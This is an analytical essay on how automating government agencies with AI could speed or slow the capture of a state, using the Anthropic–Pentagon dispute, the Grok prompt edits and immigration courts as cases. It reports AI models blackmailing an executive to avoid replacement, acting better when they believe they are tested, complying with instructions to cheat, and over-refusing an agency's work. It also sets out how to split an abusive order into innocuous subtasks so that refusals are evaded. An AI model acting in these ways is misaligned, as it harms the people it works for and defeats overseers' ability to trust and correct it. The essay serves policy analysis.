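Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, shows how some of these layers work inside a government. It describes Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model Claude for national security users. Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Defense Department or its contractors, the company could not access, alter or shut down their copy. To change the model's trained behaviour, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud companies tested before approving it.

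Anthropic had limited means of enforcing its usage rules. Its commercial models have safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can see neither the score nor the prompt. Lin's order calls the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an official had broken it, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone in the government had told it. Enforcement therefore relied on human whistleblowers, and automation would leave fewer of them.

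A leader can redirect an automated office most quickly and quietly by changing the model's system prompt or permissions. Permissions matter as much as instructions. If the tax authority lets a model that could previously only recommend audits also send tax demands, nobody has to approve a demand before it goes out, even though the model's instructions haven't changed.

### What happened when someone edited Grok

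The AI company xAI runs a chatbot called Grok, which answers users on Elon Musk's social network X. According to xAI, someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation early on 14 May 2025, bypassing the company's review process. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

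Those promises did not prevent a worse incident on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update that had activated old code for 16 hours, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

Neither change required xAI to retrain the model, and each altered Grok's replies to the public within hours. This is good evidence that whoever can edit the instructions of a single shared system can redirect the whole system at once. It is weaker evidence about agencies that each run their own system.

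People noticed both changes quickly because Grok's replies were public and bizarre. A taxpayer who receives an audit letter sees only that letter, which looks like any other. But the incidents also suggest that side effects might expose a clumsy captor. In May, some of Grok's replies even mentioned instructions from its creators. If a captor told an audit system to be hard on the opposition, its letters might reveal the reason. Testing the prompt privately first would reduce that risk.

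### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The developer of an agency's AI may obstruct even a leader who controls the agency. This makes developers a new check on government and a new target for pressure. The US Defense Department and Anthropic have fought over this since late 2025.

The department had already signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked to be allowed to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two bans.

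In January 2026 the department extended the demand to every supplier. Defense One reported that the department's new strategy required "any lawful use" language in all AI contracts and ruled out models with ideological "tuning". On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

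Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that one threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. He argued that autonomous weapons needed more reliable AI than yet existed. He objected to surveillance because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

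DW reported that a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance. If he and Amodei were both sincere, they disagreed more about who should decide what the military does than about what it should do.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave heavy users such as the Defense Department six months to make the transition. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

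Lin's order quotes a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael that gives the government's reasons. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also accused the company of wanting "an approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic had said the department would need to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban.

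Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a broader case for the government, arguing that commanders can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of something they depend on. His point is serious and also applies outside the military. A developer that can refuse a would-be autocrat can also refuse an elected government whose policies it dislikes. Voters can remove a government that misuses its powers, but not the people who run an AI company.

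Each side has so far won in court, under different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it did not trust the company. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract that "we are very close here", which does not suggest a fear of sabotage. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

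On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a broader law. The majority opinion, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk even if it restricts its product openly and means well, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had said it had no remote switch. The judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions for ever.

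Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also describes the law as a potentially coercive tool. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases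 since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

### What a developer's refusal is worth

Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days of Trump's post. On the day of the post, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The State Department told staff in an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. Six months later, Lin held that the president's directive was part of an unlawful retaliation. Human officials had already carried it out, which fits the evidence that officials usually comply.

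Removing a supplier is easier than redirecting an office, because the agency still needs something to do the work. The Defense Department, which used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, gave itself 180 days to replace the model. A developer's refusal might therefore delay a captor by months if the model does essential work, but hardly at all if it is an optional chatbot.

Even that delay depends on the other developers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised the concerns Anthropic had, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department on the day of the break. If a leader needs only one willing supplier, the most cautious developer has little power to stop him. The threat of exclusion also makes the other developers less likely to object.

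But because Anthropic refused, the public learned which uses were in dispute, and both sides had to defend their positions before judges. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, current employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic. If software replaces the officials who might have objected to an order, the developers' staff may be among the few people left who can object. But they can't object to what they don't know about, and an agency can abuse a model it already has by editing the system prompt, without asking the developer for anything.

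### Henchmen and law-following AI

The model itself might also refuse an order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of loyal AI agent. A law-following AI serves its principal, the person or body it works for, but refuses to break the law. An "AI henchman" breaks the law when its principal is likely to gain more than it loses by doing so.

An AI henchman would be careful about when it broke the law. *Law-Following AI* compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so the police don't stop the car. In a tax office, such an AI might follow every procedure and still choose its audits from a list of the president's critics. Its good behaviour elsewhere would make the abuse harder to find.

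The threat of liability would restrain an AI henchman less in government than in business. A company that breaks the law can expect to pay damages, so an AI that protects the company's interests has some reason to stay within the law. Government officials often have immunity, as the two managers of Michigan's fraud system did. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore think it especially important that government AI treat the law as binding for its own sake.

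They also argue that this would only extend an old principle. In American law, people who act for others have no duty to obey unlawful instructions, and they can't escape liability by saying they were following orders. Governments act through people, so the law controls governments partly by placing duties on those people. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, although its extent is unclear. If AI takes over the work without the duties, it removes a restraint on government that the law relies on.

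Designing AI to follow the law used to seem technically hopeless, because programmers would have had to translate every law into code. Current models can read statutes and judgments and reason about them, and *Law-Following AI* suggests that they could consult a lawyer in hard cases. The paper also says that they are unlikely to follow the law by default, partly because some customers will want systems that are willing to break it for them.

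### Which law, and whose reading of it?

The proposal's supporters are unsure which laws an AI should follow, beyond core ones such as constitutional and criminal law. They would let it take some actions that might turn out to be illegal, because an AI that refused whenever there was any doubt about legality would be useless.

The Anthropic dispute shows how hard it can be to tell whether an order is lawful. Suppose an AI agent had been running the Defense Department's procurement in March 2026 when Hegseth ordered Anthropic's removal. Two of the three appeals judges later thought the order lawful under one statute, and Lin thought it unlawful under another. The appeals judges also disagreed about what "manipulate" meant. Even an agent with excellent legal skills could not have known for certain what to do. It could reasonably have carried out the removal, since the company could sue and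 a court could reverse it, but an order to destroy records would deserve more caution.

Who holds authority can be as unclear as what the law requires. A president might dismiss the head of an agency while a court orders the agency to keep taking instructions from her. An AI designed to obey its lawful principal would have to decide whether that was the president or the agency head. Human officials face the same choice, but they tend to make it gradually and to reach different answers. Thousands of copies of a model might all choose the same side within minutes, settling the dispute in practice before a court could.

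Someone therefore has to interpret the law for the AI. If government lawyers do it, a leader who controls them can have almost any order declared lawful. If the developer does it, a private company gets something close to a veto. If the AI relies on its own reading, no accountable person has made the decision. As a compromise, the AI could accept court rulings as final, treat official legal advice as strong but rebuttable evidence, and pause when an irreversible act depends on a doubtful reading of the law. This would not help much against someone who also controls the courts.

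Motive is an even harder problem, because many legal prohibitions depend on why someone acted, and scholars dispute whether an AI can have motives at all. *Law-Following AI* suggests that an AI could often avoid the forbidden act whatever its state of mind, for example by never making false statements to obtain money. That works for fraud, but not for selective audits. Auditing a donor is ordinarily lawful and becomes an abuse only when the donor was chosen for an improper reason. The president may be the only person who knows that reason.

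An AI that obeys the law would also permit abuses that the law allows. According to Amodei, the government could lawfully buy and combine data on millions of Americans, and a perfectly law-following AI would help. Anthropic's contract forbade this, but nobody elected Anthropic, and the argument for relying on law is that it has democratic legitimacy. The case for further limits is strongest when a leader is changing the law to suit himself. After Fidesz rewrote Hungary's constitution, for example, a law-following AI there would have followed Fidesz's rules.

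### What the developers have written down

Some developers have published rules that go beyond obeying the law. In its constitution, a 2026 statement of how Claude should behave, Anthropic notes that seizures of power have needed soldiers, officials and other citizens to cooperate. It asks Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

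Under the constitution, legitimacy depends on whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or relies on concealment. A new government that openly changes the order in which it processes disability claims would meet these criteria, but a secret instruction to lose claims from opposition districts would not, even if some law could be stretched to permit it. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general models. The company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, and governments are especially likely to want specialised models.

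OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's highest rules override those of the business or agency that deploys a model, and the deployer's rules override the user's. The company says that its models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, or be used to erode participation in civic life. An agency's system prompt ranks below these rules, so if training has made the model follow the ranking, they should still apply after a captor edits the prompt.

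Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal, the draft puts human control above finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. It mainly addresses the danger that AI will escape the control of the people in charge. A leader who has captured an agency is one of those people, so requiring models to stay under human control would not be enough to stop him.

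### What models have done when asked

Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct either a human or an AI model to report results on their behalf, in tasks where a false report earned more money. One task was reporting die rolls and another was declaring income for tax. Most of the human agents refused instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the models mostly complied.

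The researchers could reduce the models' cheating by adding a warning that forbade the particular kind of cheating, but this usually did not eliminate it. In an automated office, where the warning is placed matters as much as how well it works, because a captor who controls the system prompt can delete any warning in it.

The experiment involved small private lies rather than orders from a government, so the results can't show how often a model would help a president punish his opponents. The human agents also had little to lose by refusing, unlike an official with a mortgage, and the models are now old. But the experiment is evidence against assuming that an AI will be at least as scrupulous as the person it replaces.

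Tests also don't reliably show how a model will behave in a real office. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Models from several developers often blackmailed him, despite being trained to avoid harming people. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. Such a model might therefore behave much better in an agency's tests than in use.

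Training can also make a model refuse too much. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from the agency's staff. According to Lin's order, Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. The agency had a legitimate mission and good reason to complain. But if agencies regularly ask developers to remove refusals, a developer may struggle to distinguish an honest request from one meant to enable abuse.

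### Dividing an order into innocent parts

A model can refuse an order only if it has enough information to recognise what is wrong with it. Suppose a president's aide wants to audit a rival's donors. A well-trained model would probably refuse a direct request. But the aide could ask one copy to compile a list of political donors from public records, which journalists do all the time. Another could match a list of names to tax numbers. A third could look for errors in the returns attached to those numbers, and a fourth could draft the audit letters.

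None of these requests is improper on its own, and the copy of the model that drafts the letters doesn't need information about how the names were chosen. Leaders can divide work among human officials too, as Reagan's appointees did when they kept career staff out of meetings. But officials talk to colleagues and remember earlier tasks, while an agency can give each copy of a model only the file it needs and no memory of anything else.

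A refusal is also less final from a model than from a person. An official who refuses an aide's illegal request becomes a witness to it. If a model refuses, the aide can start a new conversation, rephrase the request and try again, perhaps fifty times. Unless someone reviews the logs, the earlier refusals have no effect. Giving the model better values would not solve this alone. It would need to see enough of the whole process to connect the donor list with the audits, or another system would have to watch for such connections. That could stop some abuses, but it would also give an AI a broad view of confidential government work.

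### Could AI resist better than people?

Davidson warns about AI-enabled coups, but he also argues that well-designed AI could resist abuse more reliably than people do. Officials may fear losing their jobs, and if one refuses an order, a leader can usually find someone more willing, as happened at the Environmental Protection Agency.

A leader who wants an unlawful order carried out can look for a more willing official or threaten a reluctant one's pension. Neither tactic works if every copy of a model refuses the order. Before deployment, testers could also give the model thousands of improper orders in many different forms and correct the failures they found, which isn't possible with a human civil service.

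The same uniformity makes failures worse, because a wording that deceives one copy will probably deceive them all, whereas a thousand officials are unlikely to share the same blind spot. The resistance would also last only as long as the leader kept using that model. He could replace it with a more obedient one, as the Defense Department set out to replace Claude, and that might be easier than replacing a thousand people. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest where the leader cannot change the supplier or the training unless someone independent agrees.

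## What automation does not shorten

Some steps in capture are slow because a law fixes a date or somebody outside the government has to agree, and obedient AI changes neither constraint. The fifth premise of the argument for rapid capture is that these remaining checks can't react in time, so their slowness could help the government.

### Steps that wait for a date or a vote

The table lists the main steps of this kind, using the United States as the example.

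| Step | What sets its length | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress, then three-quarters of the states | Drafting and lobbying |
| Fixed terms | The date a term ends, unless the law lets someone end it sooner | Finding a successor |
| Elections | Dates in the Constitution and in statutes | Campaigning |
| Budgets | A vote of Congress | Preparing the request |
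| Regional governments | The consent of up to 50 states, which run elections and most policing | Negotiating with them |
| Courts | Judges' tenure, hearings and appeals | Drafting arguments and judgments |

AI would mostly help with preparation. A ministry could draft its budget overnight but might still wait months for the vote. In the United States, the federal government can't generally order state officials to carry out its programmes. A president who redirected every federal agency's software would still face fifty state governments with their own officials and systems.

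A delay that the law creates can also disappear when the law changes. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may dismiss members of independent agencies at will. Satterthwaite reports in *Key Trump Deportation Strategies* that within ten days President Trump had removed the three remaining members of the Election Assistance Commission. The ruling ended their legal protection in a day, and automation played no part. Removing them did not give the president control of any state's election, because the commission does not run elections. It certifies voting machines, distributes federal election grants and advises the states.

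### Davidson's doubt about the United States

Even Davidson doubts that a gradual takeover of the United States could be quick. He told 80,000 Hours that it was hard to see how a leader who removed checks one at a time could soon reach "absolute hard power", meaning full control of the military. Such a leader would have to change the Constitution very significantly. That takes supermajorities in both houses of Congress, and senators face election only every six years. Three-quarters of the states (38 of 50) must also approve, not two-thirds as Davidson said, which strengthens his point.

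Suppose a party has 50 of the 100 senators and needs 67. At the next election 34 seats are up, and the party already holds 17 of them. It would have to win all 34. More realistically, it would need two or three elections, which would take at least four years.

Davidson's doubt concerns a much more ambitious goal than capturing one agency. Someone could make a benefits agency lose claims from opposition districts without amending the Constitution. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a whole state could be captured within days, but not that parts of it could.

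Davidson also named some shortcuts. A leader could create a new legislature of doubtful legality and press judges into accepting it in place of the old one, as he says happened in Venezuela. This avoids the slow work of winning votes but requires control of the courts, so it is quick only where judges are already weak. A president could also use ordinary powers to automate the armed forces carelessly and then take power by force, which Davidson treats as a change from gradual takeover to military coup. This would not require an amendment, but the government would first have to install AI throughout much of the military.

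AI might also help a leader win consent faster. Rob Wiblin, Davidson's interviewer, imagined a leader with tens of millions of AI agents, enough to assign the equivalent of ten people to winning over each member of Congress. Davidson added that whoever controlled the AI might also have a lot of money for members' re-election campaigns and could bring new jobs to their districts. If this worked on sitting members, the leader would not have to wait for an election.

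Both men saw reasons to doubt that it would work so well. People tend to trust sources they have known for years, even when others make clever arguments, and opponents would probably notice an attempt to change the Constitution. Davidson did not rule out AI that is vastly superhuman at political strategy, but he did not think it the most likely outcome. If he is right, AI would shorten the search for votes somewhat, but not to days.

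### A judge's work and a judge's authority

AI can already do much of a judge's work, such as summarising evidence, finding precedents and drafting a judgment. But people obey a judgment because of who issued it. A bank has a legal duty to comply with a court order to freeze an account. If a ministry's software produced the same text, the bank would have no such duty, and the account holder could easily challenge a freeze.

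Even a human judge may lack this authority, as the three disputed judges on Poland's Constitutional Tribunal did. A captor therefore has to control people whom others recognise as judges, by replacing or influencing those in office.

AI could help with the second method. If judges came to rely on a drafting system, whoever wrote its instructions could bias thousands of judgments without removing anyone. A busy judge, like a busy official, might miss a small bias. A judge who noticed it could reject the draft, but how safely would depend on who could dismiss her.

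Federal judges in the ordinary American courts serve for life. Removing one takes a majority of the House of Representatives and two-thirds of the Senate. Satterthwaite counts more than 860 of these judges. A 2018 study she cites found nearly 12,800 other officials deciding cases inside federal agencies, about 15 for every life-tenured judge. These officials work for the executive branch and handle matters such as veterans' benefits, patents and deportation.

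### How the executive changed its immigration courts

Immigration judges decide whether the government may deport someone and whether to grant asylum. Regulations require them to use independent judgment, but the attorney general appoints them and they work for the Justice Department. The lawyers who argue for deportation work for another executive department.

At least 721 immigration judges were serving when Trump returned to office in January 2025. By June 2026, according to Satterthwaite, the administration had dismissed at least 130, including supervisors and appeal judges. Most learned of their dismissal from a Friday afternoon email that cited Article II of the Constitution and gave no reason.

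Judges who often granted asylum were the most likely to be dismissed. The New York Times' *Immigration judges are purged as Trump speeds deportations* found that dismissed judges had granted it to 46% of applicants under the current administration, compared with 15% for judges who kept their jobs and about 6% for new appointees. Satterthwaite found the same pattern among judges hired in April and July 2023, whose records are easy to compare. Of the 24 dismissed judges in this group with public data, 14 had granted asylum more often than both the national average and their own court's average. Of the 20 who remained, 15 had granted it less often than both.

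Replacing immigration judges took longer than removing them. NPR's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (2026) reported in February that the number of judges had fallen by about a quarter in a year, even counting new hires, and that two courts had none. The government advertised for "deportation judges", offered bonuses of up to 25% of base pay in some cities, and authorised up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary judges. According to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *EOIR Announces Fiscal Year 2026 Significant Accomplishments* (2026), the courts hired more than 300 permanent judges and completed nearly 974,000 cases in the year to September 2026, both records.

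Judges granted asylum in fewer than 10% of cases in early 2026, the lowest rate in the available data. The New York Times still found a decline after adjusting for applicants' nationality, arrival date and detention status. Fear among the judges who stayed probably contributed. In *Deportations Are Spiking. Judges Say Their Hands Are Being Forced* (Katz, 2026), one serving judge said colleagues now understood that "following the law can risk their job" if the law conflicted with current policy.

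An elected president may tighten asylum policy and appoint judges who favour that. A Justice Department spokesman told the New York Times that many people who entered under President Biden had no legitimate claim to asylum, and the White House said that voters had elected Trump to enforce immigration law. The government can also point to a fall in the backlog of cases, which exceeded three million under Biden, and to the Biden administration's dismissal of at least six judges whom Trump had appointed. The department did not explain how it chose which judges to dismiss, but if it chose them based on their rulings, as the figures suggest, that is hard to reconcile with a duty to judge each case independently.

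Satterthwaite, the United Nations' special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, describes the result as capture. That term fits the method better than the purpose, since the administration was pursuing a policy it had announced to voters rather than an obvious private gain. The change took about a year and a half with human judges.

AI could have shortened the search for replacements. Federal law defines an immigration judge as an attorney whom the attorney general appoints, so software can't hold the post unless Congress changes the law. But if AI had drafted the decisions, the department could have used 100 compliant lawyers instead of hundreds of recruits and a reserve of military lawyers. To complete 974,000 cases in a year of 250 working days, each would have had to sign about 39 decisions a day, or one every 12 minutes.

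### Monitoring and steering judges with software

The immigration courts also show how officials can use software to steer the judges who remain on the bench. Two federal employees told the New York Times that White House and Justice Department officials studied statistics on how often judges granted asylum. The chief immigration judge received daily reports on decisions to release people on bond, according to a Justice Department official. Her office sometimes emailed judges to ask why they had granted bond.

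Satterthwaite received information that in some courts the computer system stopped staff from scheduling hearings more than six months ahead. A judge could still decide the case either way, but the person facing deportation might have too little time to find a lawyer or collect evidence. A single software setting can affect cases this way in every courtroom that uses the system.

Courts also scheduled more sessions in which one judge hears 60 to 100 people in half a day. If half a day means four hours, each person gets about two and a half to four minutes. A judge with so little time would have good reason to accept whatever a drafting system produced.

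The officials who monitored these judges needed only simple statistics. A language model could also read every decision and flag those whose reasoning the attorney general might dislike. That would make it harder for a judge to protect herself by denying most applications and granting asylum only in the strongest cases.

Automation doesn't expose life-tenured judges to dismissal in the same way. After the administration told immigration judges to stop holding bond hearings for almost everyone who had entered the country illegally, many detainees went to the ordinary federal courts, where judges have repeatedly ruled their detention unlawful. This check works only for people who bring a case, and the New York Times found a sharp rise in the number of detainees who gave up theirs. Satterthwaite adds that even life-tenured judges depend on the executive for security and building management.

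### The appeal over dismissed immigration judges

The Justice Department dismissed two supervising immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, on 14 February 2025, effective that day. Both appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board within a week. A judge at the board ordered the department to reinstate them because it had skipped the procedure the law required.

The Merit Systems Protection Board itself overturned that order in *Jackler and Jaroch Consolidation v. Department of Justice* (2026). It held that immigration judges are "inferior officers" who exercise significant authority on behalf of the United States, and that the attorney general's constitutional power to remove them overrides the protection Congress gave them. The board therefore concluded that it had no jurisdiction to hear their appeals. Trump had earlier removed the board's only Democratic member. The board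 has since cited the ruling in the appeals of 11 more immigration judges, *Consolidation 11 Terminated DOJ Immigration Judges*.

Jackler and Jaroch then went to the Federal Circuit, an appeals court. In June 2026 it agreed to have all its judges hear the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). Ricketts (2026), in *Quick Take*, notes that the court's rules describe skipping the usual panel of three as "almost never justified". The hearing is on 10 December 2026, nearly 22 months after the dismissals. If the two win, they may get their jobs back, but the department will have had that time to reshape the immigration courts without them.

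The law does not clearly favour the government. An article in Lawfare points out that the Supreme Court has consistently upheld job protection for inferior officers. *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*, from Senator Van Hollen's office, describes a brief in which Democratic lawmakers argue that *Slaughter* does not settle this case because it concerned principal officers, a higher rank. They also see no clear limit to the board's reasoning, since many other career officials exercise authority too.

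Under the board's reasoning, officials lose their protection against dismissal because they have significant authority. That reasoning could matter more as agencies automate. If an agency gave its routine decisions to AI and kept a few people to set the rules and decide the hard cases, those people would have more authority than the staff AI replaced. The government could then argue more easily that it may dismiss them at will, even though they would be the only people left in the agency who could refuse an order.

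### Acting before a court can

Some of the bodies in the table must consent before a government can act. Moving quickly doesn't let a government spend next year's budget before it is approved, or amend the constitution before the states have voted. Courts usually respond to what a government has already done or begun to do, so the worry about speed in O'Keefe and colleagues' Lawfare agenda applies much more to them than to bodies that must consent in advance.

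The usual way to stop a government quickly is an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In an American federal court, plaintiffs who can't wait for a full trial ask for a preliminary injunction. They must show that they are likely to win, and that without the order they will probably suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. The judge also weighs the hardship on each side and the public interest. A ruling normally takes days or weeks, because both sides submit evidence. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before the government has replied. It expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

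A court can't act until somebody who has suffered harm, or expects to, finds out and files a case. If the harm is already done, an injunction can only order the government to undo it. That works well for a stopped benefit, which the agency can restart and backdate, but less well for a frozen business account, because the business may have closed by then. If a government has published its opponents' tax returns, no order can make them private again. The victims may be able to sue for money, but immunity often protects the government and its officials.

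Suppose an automated tax authority freezes the accounts of 300 opposition campaign offices on the Thursday evening before a Tuesday election. Lawyers file a case on Friday, a judge issues a restraining order on Saturday, and the banks release the money on Monday morning. The court has acted about as fast as courts ever do, but the campaigns have had no access to their money for three of the last four days before the vote.

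If the governing party then wins narrowly, nobody can prove that the freeze decided the result, and a judge would be very reluctant to order a new election. The new legislature can lawfully change the rules for courts and budgets. A quick unlawful act is most useful to someone trying to capture the state when it helps decide who will control the slower institutions.

People could also carry out such a freeze without AI. The Justice Department dismissed judges in a day without it, and the courts argued about the dismissals for almost two years. But without AI, the tax authority would need dozens of clerks to prepare 300 freezes, and any of those clerks might warn the campaigns on Wednesday. A court that hears about a plan in advance can forbid it before any harm occurs, so losing such warnings may matter more than the extra speed.

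A single court order could also stop an automated system more completely than it could stop a thousand officers, since one change to the instructions would reach every copy. That only helps if the agency obeys, and ICE's New York office largely did not. Injunctions may also cover fewer people than they used to, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges generally can't extend an injunction to people who are not part of the case. The 300 offices might each have to join the lawsuit or persuade the judge to treat them as a class.

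### How much time AI could save

A simple calculation shows how much the slow legal steps limit the time AI can save. Its numbers are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose capture takes T months without AI. A share p of that time is staff work, such as finding replacements and training them, and AI makes this work s times as fast. The rest consists of votes, terms and court cases, which AI doesn't affect. The new duration is

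T × [(1 − p) + p/s].

Programmers call the same formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole program. If T is 36 months, p is 0.6 and s is 100, the result is 36 × (0.4 + 0.006), or about 14.6 months. AI cuts 21.6 months of staff work to about a week, but 14.4 months of legal steps remain. Making the AI even faster would save less than another week.

Ten days is about 0.9% of 36 months, so to finish in ten days, the government would have to get the share that AI doesn't affect below about 1%. Even that would not be enough if AI made staff work 100 times faster (s = 100), because 36 months of staff work alone would still take 11 days. If s were 1,000, the government would have about nine days for all its votes, appointments and court cases.

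The result depends heavily on the government's legal position. In the table, legal steps take three months for a government with a supermajority and no time for one that ignores the law.

| Case | Legal steps | Staff work without AI | Total without AI | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 14.4 months | 21.6 months | 36 months | 14.6 months |
| Staff work is only a fifth of the time | 28.8 months | 7.2 months | 36 months | 28.9 months |
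| Government already has a supermajority | 3 months | 21.6 months | 24.6 months | 3.2 months |
| Government ignores the law | None | 21.6 months | 21.6 months | About a week |

The second row is probably closer to Hungary and Poland, where judges' terms accounted for much more of the time than career officials' work did. The third row suggests that AI would be most useful to a leader who already has the votes, because staff work is most of that leader's delay.

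The formula applies only if each step starts after the last one has finished. Governments do several things at once, as Fidesz did when it changed laws while waiting for seats on the Constitutional Court. If the staff work and the legal steps in the first row happened at the same time, capture would take 21.6 months without AI and 14.4 months with it. AI would then save about seven months instead of 21, and it would save no time if the legal steps took longer than the staff work.

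The formula also assumes the AI is already in place. If installing it took three years, including that time would bring the first row to more than four years, longer than capture without AI.

Only the last row gives a result in days, and that result depends on everyone else cooperating. The banks would have to accept freezes that a court had forbidden, and the police would have to enforce dismissals that judges had declared void. State governments and the army would have to recognise officials with no legal claim to their posts. If any of them refused, the government would have to persuade, replace or force them, which it could not do by changing a system prompt.

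## Safeguards that would keep takeover slow or visible

Most proposals for preventing rapid capture would either make an automated agency harder to redirect or ensure that somebody outside the agency finds out if it is redirected. An order to audit political opponents is a good test of these proposals, because Nixon's White House tried to get the tax authority to do this in 1972 and a human commissioner stopped it.

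In a fully automated tax agency, AI would choose which returns to audit, examine them and send out the letters. A president's aide who wanted to audit 200 of the opposition's campaign staff could give the system their names. Or he could have someone add a rule to its system prompt to look more closely at anyone with consultancy income from an organisation less than two years old. If the opposition is a new party, this rule would select nearly all its campaign staff, along with a few thousand other people, and it would read like ordinary tax work.

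### A legal duty to refuse illegal orders

A legislature could require government AI to refuse illegal orders and comply with court orders, rather than obey whoever controls it. Agencies would buy only models trained to follow the law, and testers would try to make each model break the law before an agency switched it on. In their Lawfare agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically. For example, a court might send the system a digitally signed order, and the system would stop at once instead of waiting for an official to pass the order on. ICE's New York office kept using its altered risk tool after an injunction, and automatic compliance would have made that harder.

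Since 1998, American law has made it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask employees of the tax authority to audit a particular taxpayer. An employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. A model trained to follow this law would probably refuse to audit a list of names. But the law covers requests to an "officer or employee", so a court would have to decide whether it also covers names that an aide types into a model. The reporting requirement probably wouldn't expose a disguised rule that names nobody and has a plausible purpose.

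A cautious model would also delay lawful work in unclear cases. The Forethought report warns that overcautious rules could greatly reduce productivity, which would make it easier for a power-seeking leader to remove them. Repealing a statute takes a vote, but a government may be able to reinterpret it without one. O'Keefe and colleagues see growing use of opinions by the Justice Department's own lawyers to protect legally dubious actions.

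### Several suppliers or several signatures

Two other proposals are meant to prevent whoever controls the AI from redirecting it everywhere at once. An agency could divide its cases between models from different developers, or have one developer's model check another's selections. Davidson and his co-authors recommend several suppliers for military AI. They add that separate contractors are not enough if they all build on the same developer's models.

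Using models from several suppliers would require the tax agency to pay for extra contracts, security reviews and tests, and two models might treat similar taxpayers differently. One model might refuse the list of names even if the others accepted it. But if all the models shared a system prompt, the disguised rule would reach them all. The executive can also drop a supplier whose model refuses too often.

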